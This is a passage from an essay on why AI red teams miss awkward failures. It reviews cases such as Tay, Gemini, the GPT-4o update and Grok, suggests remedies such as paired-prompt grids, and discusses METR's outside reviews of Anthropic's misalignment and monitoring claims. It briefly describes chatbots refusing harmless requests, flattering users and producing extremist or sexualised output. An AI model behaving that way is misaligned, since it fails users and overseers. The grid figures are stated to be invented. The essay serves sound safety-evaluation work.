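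Two former employees later told The New York Times that Google had not put enough photos of Black people in the software's training data. They also said the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing it. On this account, testing missed the problem because there were too few testers.

A small group of testers can, by chance, miss a failure that affects Black people, even if nobody in the group avoids the subject of race. If 2 per cent of a company's employees are Black and 50 randomly chosen employees try an app on their own family photos, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the 50 is Black. With 500 testers, the chance is close to zero.

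One possible reason nobody made a point of recruiting Black testers or collecting suitable photos is that a white manager would have found it uncomfortable to explain why she wanted them, but no employee has said that this happened.

Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. When New York Times reporters tested it eight years later with 44 images, it still couldn't find gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, although it recognised lemurs. Apple's equivalent had much the same gap. A Google spokesman said the benefit of these labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed with removing the gorilla label, at least for a while.

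Blocking the subject may well have been the right decision for users, but it also meant that outsiders could no longer check whether Google had fixed the underlying fault. Blocking a subject protects a company from embarrassment even if the fault remains.

Google's own testers caught a similar failure some years later. The company's Nest security camera used AI to determine whether a person on someone's property was familiar, and during internal testing it mistook some Black people for animals. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company rushed to fix the problem before releasing the product.

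The failure was as awkward as the one in Photos, yet someone found, recorded and reported it, and the company acted. The 2015 scandal had probably made the subject easier to raise, since an evaluator could point to the damage Google had already suffered. This fits Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' view that testers concentrate on risks that have caused public controversy. But the story comes from one anonymous person, who did not say whether the testers were looking for this fault or found it by accident.

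OpenAI also knew about an awkward failure in DALL-E 2 before the public did. According to Albergotti, the company announced at launch that the image generator would show bias because some of its training data was biased. OpenAI had not solved the problem, but its staff had evidently been able to discuss it, and customers knew what to expect. Albergotti thinks this candour gave the company time and earned it goodwill.

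### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, a group of users had got it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft published its explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. Microsoft said its developers had built filters, studied how diverse groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it under various conditions. They had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

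If that is accurate, the process broke down at the first stage. Microsoft's developers knew that people might try to make Tay say offensive things and had talked about it enough to build defences, but they did not imagine one particular method. A taboo on racism or obscenity would have left Tay with few defences against abuse of any kind. Microsoft's statement did not describe the vulnerability, so an outsider can't judge how obvious it should have been.

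Microsoft said the specific purpose of its stress tests was to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". A tester with that goal works with a friendly user in mind. Similarly, OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people enjoyed flattery.

Microsoft may also have been encouraged by its success in China, where about 40 million people were using a similar chatbot called XiaoIce. Experience with one group of users can make a team confident about another group that behaves differently. Microsoft also saw the public release partly as a way to learn, since it expected Tay to improve by talking with more people. A company that treats its customers as testers has less reason to try to anticipate every failure before release.

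### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that posts publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'…* reports that the problem peaked on 8 July, a few days after Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok. Anyone reading X could see the posts, so discovering them took no special skill.

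xAI first responded by crediting "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). Later that week it apologised and blamed "deprecated code" in an update for making Grok too easily influenced by other people's posts, including extremist ones.

The apology gives a technical cause, but the breakdown could still have happened at any of the five stages. The developers might never have considered that Grok could copy extremists, they might have tested the version without the faulty code, or somebody might have seen the problem and kept quiet. We see no sign of a taboo, but we have too little information to rule one out.

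In late December 2025, users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an analysis of one 24-hour period that found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Its article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to produce nudity but complied with requests for skimpy clothing. X first restricted the feature to paying users, and later blocked all altered images of real people in revealing clothing.

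X publicly put the responsibility on users. On 4 January 2026, its safety team announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out Against Grok's 'Digital Undressing'*.

Employees had apparently seen the danger earlier. The television station KEYT cites a November report in The Information that staff at X worried that Grok's image generator could spread illegal or otherwise harmful images. According to the same report, X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok…*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also found that xAI had ignored internal warnings. xAI answered KEYT's request for comment with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

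Sexual material was not a taboo subject at xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in spring 2025 the company asked employees on one team to sign a waiver pledging to work with profane content, including sexual material. It also released AI companions designed to be sexually appealing. If these reports are right, people at the company had imagined the failure and reported the risk, and leaders went ahead because they wanted more users.

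Employees at xAI may have found it awkward to argue for restraint. An insider told IBTimes UK that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content, and the outlet notes that he had long criticised what he calls "woke" censorship. An employee who wanted tighter limits might have worried about sounding like a censor, just as one at Google might have worried about sounding like an opponent of diversity. But some employees at X and xAI did give warnings.

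### Comparing the cases

In three of the six failures that reached the public (Gemini's images, the GPT-4o update and Grok's images), people inside the company reportedly raised the problem before outsiders did. These cases count against the second premise, because those people had not avoided the subject.

This tally probably exaggerates how often insiders warn of a failure. An employee whose manager ignored her warning can tell a reporter about it, and may have a reason to, but no employee can report a warning if nobody thought of the failure. Reporters will therefore hear more about ignored warnings than about tests that nobody thought of, even if the second problem is more common.

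Successes like the Nest camera case can also stay secret for years, so the public cases are weak evidence of how often testers catch an awkward failure in time.

Outsiders exposed Tay in less than a day because a group of people set out to break it. Exposing the error in Google Photos took perhaps two months. Alciné found it when he looked at his own pictures, which suggests that his advantage over Google's testers was having the right photographs rather than freedom from Google's unwritten rules.

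| Case | What failed | Who found it, and when | What the company said | Where the process broke down | Signs of a taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | The app labelled two Black people as gorillas | One of the people pictured, about two months after release | It was appalled and would work on better recognition of darker skin | Testing: too few employees tried the app, according to two of them | None reported |
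| Tay, 2016 | The chatbot posted offensive messages | Hostile users, within 24 hours | It had overlooked one specific attack | Imagining: the developers did not foresee the method | None: Microsoft had prepared for other abuse |
| Gemini images, 2024 | The tool drew historical figures as the wrong race and refused some harmless requests | Social media users, nearly three weeks after release | Its tuning overcorrected, and Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing | Testing, or acting if the reported warning is genuine | Some: anonymous employees described fear, but also a warning |
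| GPT-4o update, 2025 | ChatGPT flattered and validated users | Ordinary users, almost immediately | It trusted good ratings over testers' doubts | Testing and acting | Little: staff had discussed sycophancy |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | The chatbot praised Hitler | X users, within days of an announced update | Deprecated code made it too easily influenced by users' posts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | The tool made sexualised images of real people | X users and the press, by late December 2025 | Users who made illegal content would face consequences | Acting: leaders reportedly ignored warnings | None about sex, but perhaps some about asking for restrictions |
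| Nest camera, some years after 2015 | The camera mistook some Black people for animals | Google's own testers, before release | No public statement known | It didn't: Google reportedly fixed the fault in time | None: testers reported an awkward failure |

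## Ways to widen the search, and reasons to keep some limits

A remedy has to suit the stage at which a company misses or disregards a problem. More attentive managers would not have helped Microsoft's developers foresee the attack on Tay. Where managers reportedly had a warning and disregarded it, a longer list of tests would have made no difference.

Most of the proposed remedies come from other kinds of work. No published study appears to have given a remedy to one internal red team, withheld it from a similar team, and compared the failure categories each tried.

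| Remedy | Stage | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous nominations | Imagining | Borrowed from research on silence in other workplaces |
| Assigned dissent | Imagining | Borrowed from experiments on group decisions |
| Assigned subjects and paired prompts | Testing | Partly tested: assigning subjects changed what people tested in an AI red-teaming exercise |
| A log of declined subjects | Testing | Untested |
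| An independent reporting line and written replies | Reporting and acting | Borrowed from surveys of hospitals, offices and other workplaces |
| Outside reviewers | Any | Used at AI companies, but not compared with an inside team on the same model |
| Opt-outs and mental health support | Testing | Borrowed from actors, therapists, photographers and moderators |

### Ideas that nobody wants to own

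Anonymous nomination is probably the easiest way to get awkward failures onto a test plan. Before testing starts, a coordinator from outside the product team asks everyone involved for three ways the model could hurt somebody or embarrass the company, including any they would rather not mention in a meeting. The coordinator merges duplicates, removes details that would identify the writer and circulates the list. Someone then has to take responsibility for each item, or the list will be ignored.

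Majumdar and colleagues recommend holding a pre-mortem before development begins, in which the team supposes that its project has already failed and works out why. This makes criticism easier, since nobody has to predict that a colleague's design will fail. It also happens early enough for engineers to change the basic design, the subject that so angered the weather software's leaders once the product existed.

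Anonymity does little for people who expect managers to ignore them. It also offers little protection in a team of six if only one member knows anything about eating disorders, because the others can guess who raised the topic. And it can't bring out ideas that nobody has had.

A company can roughly estimate how much its list of possible failures leaves out with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two groups write lists without consulting each other. One names 40 failures, the other names 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second group named half of the first group's failures, so its 30 may be about half of all the failures that could be named, which would make the total about 60. The two lists contain 50 different failures, so about ten would be missing from both.

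This calculation assumes that the groups think independently and that every failure is equally easy to think of. A shared taboo violates both assumptions. If both groups avoid a subject, its failures appear on neither list and the estimate comes out too low. Getting one list from people who have never worked at the company would help.

### Assigned dissent

Another approach is to appoint someone to disagree. Majumdar and his co-authors recount that after the surprise of the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, or "the opposite side", to challenge prevailing assumptions. Disagreeing is an appointed objector's job, which ought to make a taboo subject safer to raise. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether objections from an appointed objector have the same effect as sincere ones.

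Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that appeared to come from other members of their group, but that the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Another member, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B dissented, some participants believed this was B's true opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

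Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read. People who had faced a devil's advocate tended to list thoughts that supported their original view and did not explore new views.

One possible reason was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. This time the measure was the number and quality of participants' solutions. A sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position.

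Those experiments measured thinking, but another, with 201 employees and managers, is closer to the search for failures. It examined whether groups of three looked mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth also said that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger can free other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong.

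Unlike a devil's advocate, a red teamer can produce evidence, so Nemeth's results don't undermine the whole practice. A transcript in which the chatbot praises a desert umbrella shop is equally damning whether or not the tester cares about flattery. The results matter more in the planning meeting, where nobody has a transcript yet and people can defend a proposed test only by argument.

Anonymous nominations may have an advantage over assigned devil's advocates. *Conviction by proxy*, an essay about running meetings, argues that an anonymous doubt differs from an assigned one because somebody in the organisation really holds it. The essay acknowledges that this argument assumes devil's advocates fail because people think them insincere. That assumption is plausible, and a company could easily test it. Half of its planning meetings could receive an objection labelled as an anonymous colleague's,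 and the other half the same objection labelled as an assignment. The company could then count the new tests that each meeting adds.

Sincere dissenters may also make enemies, a risk that appointing someone to argue the opposing side is meant to avoid. A manager who seeks out the one person who really dislikes the launch and asks them to speak first needs to be able to protect them.

### A grid of paired prompts

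A team that intends to "test for bias" can end up testing only the biases it is comfortable discussing. A grid with a row for each subject makes this harder. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in the group or political side they mention. Google DeepMind's exercise, in which a program picked the groups at random, showed that assigning groups can change what people test, but not that it reveals more failures overall.

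The results in this grid are invented. Testers planned 40 pairs of prompts for each row and counted the pairs in which a problem appeared in only one version or in both.

| Request | Version A | Version B | Problem | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a joke about a religion | Christians | Muslims | Refuses | 1 | 26 | 5 |
| Write a reference for a nurse | A man | A woman | Omits clinical skill | 2 | 8 | 7 |
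| Argue for a change in tax | A rise | A cut | Refuses | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge a weak business plan | The user's | A stranger's | Praises it | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Insult an ethnic group | White people | Black people | Complies | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Testers looking for unequal treatment can set aside pairs with the same result in both versions. In the row about religion, that leaves 27 pairs, and in 26 of them the chatbot refused only the joke about Muslims. If the swap made no difference, these pairs should divide like coin tosses, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million attempts. The row about nurses splits 8 to 2. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time, so the testers need more pairs before drawing a conclusion. The row about tax has only three such pairs and gives no sign of a problem.

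The fourth row changes who owns a business plan and involves no demographic group. The chatbot praised the weak plan 29 times when it belonged to the user and 11 times when it belonged to a stranger. A grid can therefore detect flattery as well as prejudice, if someone includes a row that tests for it.

A larger grid will produce false alarms. Among 100 rows with no real difference, up to about five could show a split that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. It makes sense to repeat the suspicious rows with new wording before escalating them.

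Different responses to a pair of matched prompts aren't necessarily a fault, since the company may have decided that its chatbot should be more careful with jokes about a religious minority. Some pairs are also poor tests because the two prompts aren't comparable. A chatbot should not give equal support to "vaccines save lives" and "vaccines cause autism", for example. A team testing political balance therefore needs people of different politics to check its pairs. They may disagree, and recording the disagreement is probably better than dropping the pair.

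The last row is empty because the tester declined it. In an ordinary test plan, the row would disappear. In a grid it stays, with an entry in a log that gives a reason from a short list:

- the law forbids the test
- another team is responsible
- the test would take too long
- the harm is too minor
- the tester opted out

The log should also record who accepted the gap and a date for reconsidering it. An entry takes a minute to write and would make it much easier for a later investigator to tell a taboo from a decision on scope.

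Lawyers may dislike the log, because a plaintiff could use it to show that the company knew it hadn't tested something. This risk is real, and it gives staff a reason to choose the blandest of the listed explanations. Nobody seems to have published results from using such a log in an AI red team. The grid can't include a subject that nobody nominates, so it works best when some of its rows come from the anonymous list.

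### Someone to tell, and an answer

A reporting line outside the product team lets an evaluator report a problem when the person she would normally tell designed the feature. The recipient needs the authority to delay a launch, or at least direct access to someone who has it. The separate line has little value if the recipient's bonus depends on the launch date.

Few companies have promised much of this in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent, although Anthropic scored 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit. The researchers judged documents, so the scores don't reflect unpublished procedures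 or whether companies follow their own policies.

Written replies are meant for evaluators who have stopped reporting failures because nothing came of their reports. A named manager would tell the evaluator, within two weeks for example, whether the company will fix the failure, accept it or ask for more evidence, and why. Surveys of other workplaces suggest that people speak up more when they expect to have an effect, so replies should help. But replying to 300 findings at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and a hurried manager may start pasting the same sentence into replies. A company could reserve full replies for serious findings and those the evaluator asks it to reconsider.

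An exchange over one of Anthropic's own reports shows what a proper reply to criticism can look like. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research inadequate. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR published both versions with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what METR objected to and what changed.

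Legal protection matters most when an evaluator expects retaliation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many red teamers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, so employees who doubt that reporting changes anything can follow what happens to their reports.

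However, the act counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The act would do little to help an evaluator who reports that a chatbot flatters people or stereotypes nurses, unless the company had also broken the act. It may not cover contractors at all. The European Union's general whistleblowing rules include contractors and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but declining to test an awkward subject often doesn't break any rule.

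### Letting outsiders look

Outside researchers don't depend on the company for promotion, but the company can still cut off their access, as OpenAI did to a lab whose red-teaming study broke its terms of use. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing an account, and testing for racial bias may not count as security research.

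A company could fill the gap with a safe harbour, a published promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. The promise would need conditions, such as leaving other customers' data alone and reporting a dangerous failure privately before publishing it. The main risk is that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers, so the company would still have to judge individual cases. Those judgements would be more credible if researchers could appeal to somebody outside the team whose product they found flaws in.

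Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. A useful flaw report would include the model's version, the exact prompts, and the number of attempts and failures, so that the company could repeat the test. A shared channel could also pass the report to other developers. Gemini and DALL-E had similar problems with pictures of people, so a well-documented complaint about either could have helped both companies decide what to check.

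Public exercises can also widen the search, but they usually happen late. Singh and colleagues point out that these events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built, with no direct say over systems still in development. They want discussion of what safety people can reasonably expect to start from everyday experiences of harm. Before writing the list of harms, a red team would then ask tutors, nurses or job applicants what has gone wrong for them.

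#### METR's view of Anthropic

The most detailed recent examples of outside scrutiny come from METR and show how much such scrutiny depends on the terms of access. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the company's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

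Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have reached that judgement on the same grounds.

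There was also a lot the reviewers couldn't see. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This claim concerns the imagining stage, since it means, in effect, that Anthropic has thought of the ways serious harm could happen. Someone who reads only the report can notice that a threat is missing, but can't tell whether an employee suggested it and dropped the idea after a colleague laughed.

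Other reviews involved more access. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read passages withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six people received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

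Evaluators who work on-site could ask staff which tests they had considered and abandoned. But after a few months, the evaluators might also adopt the organization's unwritten rules. Rotating them would help, though new evaluators would have to learn how everything works.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Deeper access let the evaluators learn more, but the public had to take more on trust than with the lightweight October review, from which nothing was redacted.

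Giving outside reviewers access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public despite close contact with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive non-public data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

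Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that enthusiasm for outside verification is premature. Auditors do best with standard, checkable claims, and research on losing control of AI has no settled methods for measuring the danger. In Cotra's view, people can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect. The objection is weaker for everyday failures, because anyone can rerun 40 pairs of prompts about nurses, and a company would have trouble arguing that it must keep the results secret from competitors.

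#### What the companies have promised

None of METR's reviews was an open-ended search for new kinds of failure, and the companies' published policies didn't promise one. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0 and 10 per cent on their commitment to finding previously unknown categories of risk, for example through open-ended red teaming. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. Nine companies monitored two to four areas of risk, typically weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and most didn't explain why they had left others out.

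Companies may search more widely in practice than their policies suggest. Anthropic's early crowdworker exercise was open-ended, but the researchers gave no credit for it because the company's policy didn't commit to repeating it. SB 53 may also discourage broad promises, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company could protect itself by promising to look for only three familiar dangers.

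In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, notes that it requires outside review of the company's risk reports only "in certain circumstances", and asks why anyone would ever not want such a review. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its plan will not necessarily look for what the plan omits, so the auditors' instructions will matter a lot.

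### Reasons to keep some limits

A company that takes all of this advice would be wrong, and possibly cruel, to expect every evaluator to be willing to test everything.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that the unmet mental health needs of red teamers are a critical workplace safety concern. Unlike content moderators, who mostly review what other people have made, red teamers have to play the malicious person in a conversation and keep going until the model produces something harmful. Pendse and colleagues trace particular psychological harms to this work, and the distress of the South Korean participants who tried to provoke insults about their own universities suggests that the concern is justified.

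"When Testing AI Tests Us" looks for safeguards in professions with similar demands: acting, mental health care, conflict photography and content moderation. An actor who plays a murderer may have a routine for leaving the part behind after a performance, and a red teamer could end a session in a similar way. A tester who has spent a week impersonating an abuser may, like a photographer home from a war, need to talk to someone who understands the job. The comparison is sensible, but these are proposals, so a company that adopts them should ask its testers whether they help.

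Red teamers can sign a waiver without freely consenting to the work. A contractor who needs the income may agree to tasks they would rather refuse, and an employee who joined to test for hacking hasn't agreed to write sexual abuse scenarios. xAI reportedly asked staff to sign a waiver acknowledging that the work might involve profane content, but knowing this doesn't mean they felt able to refuse. It would be better to ask people again before each distressing subject, and to have the request come from someone who doesn't write their performance review.

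Testers can also use permission to be offensive as an excuse for harassment. A man who shows colleagues pornographic output in a meeting may be reporting a failure, or he may be enjoying their discomfort. A team can warn people before showing explicit material, restrict it to those who need it, and forbid prompts that use colleagues' names or photographs. Complaints about a tester should go to somebody outside the red team. These rules govern how people handle a subject, so they need not stop anyone from testing it.

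Dangerous information calls for tighter limits. If a chatbot produces a working method for making a pathogen more contagious, every copy of the transcript is a hazard, and a shared folder of successful attacks would be valuable to a thief. Testers can stop once they have shown that the model will help, leave the technical details to specialists, and store the results separately. These limits mean that fewer people can check the work. Secrecy also makes it easy to hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones, so the general log should at least record that the test was run, who holds the result, and whether the model passed.

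There are strong clinical and moral reasons to let people refuse, but Anthropic's crowdworkers could all avoid the same subject without anyone being required to test it. The solution is to let a tester opt out and have the coordinator look for another way to cover the subject. In the example grid, the tester who declined to write ethnic insults would tell the coordinator that she is opting out, without having to say why. The log would record an opt-out but not her name. The coordinator would then have a week to find another volunteer, an outside specialist or an automated system that can run the prompts. If none is available, the manager responsible for the launch would have to sign a statement that the company is releasing the model without that test.

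Refusing a task should not affect a tester's pay or next assignment, and people who accept unpleasant work need limits on their hours. Otherwise the work will gradually go to whoever complains least, much as women ended up doing the pornography checks at the Chinese company. Automation can spare people some of the writing, but someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

The coordinator can also count opt-outs by subject. One tester in ten declining the ethnic insults reflects an ordinary range of sensitivities. But if eight in ten decline a harmless-looking row about a vice-president's favourite feature, they are unlikely to be doing so out of distress, and the coordinator should ask an outsider to run it that week.
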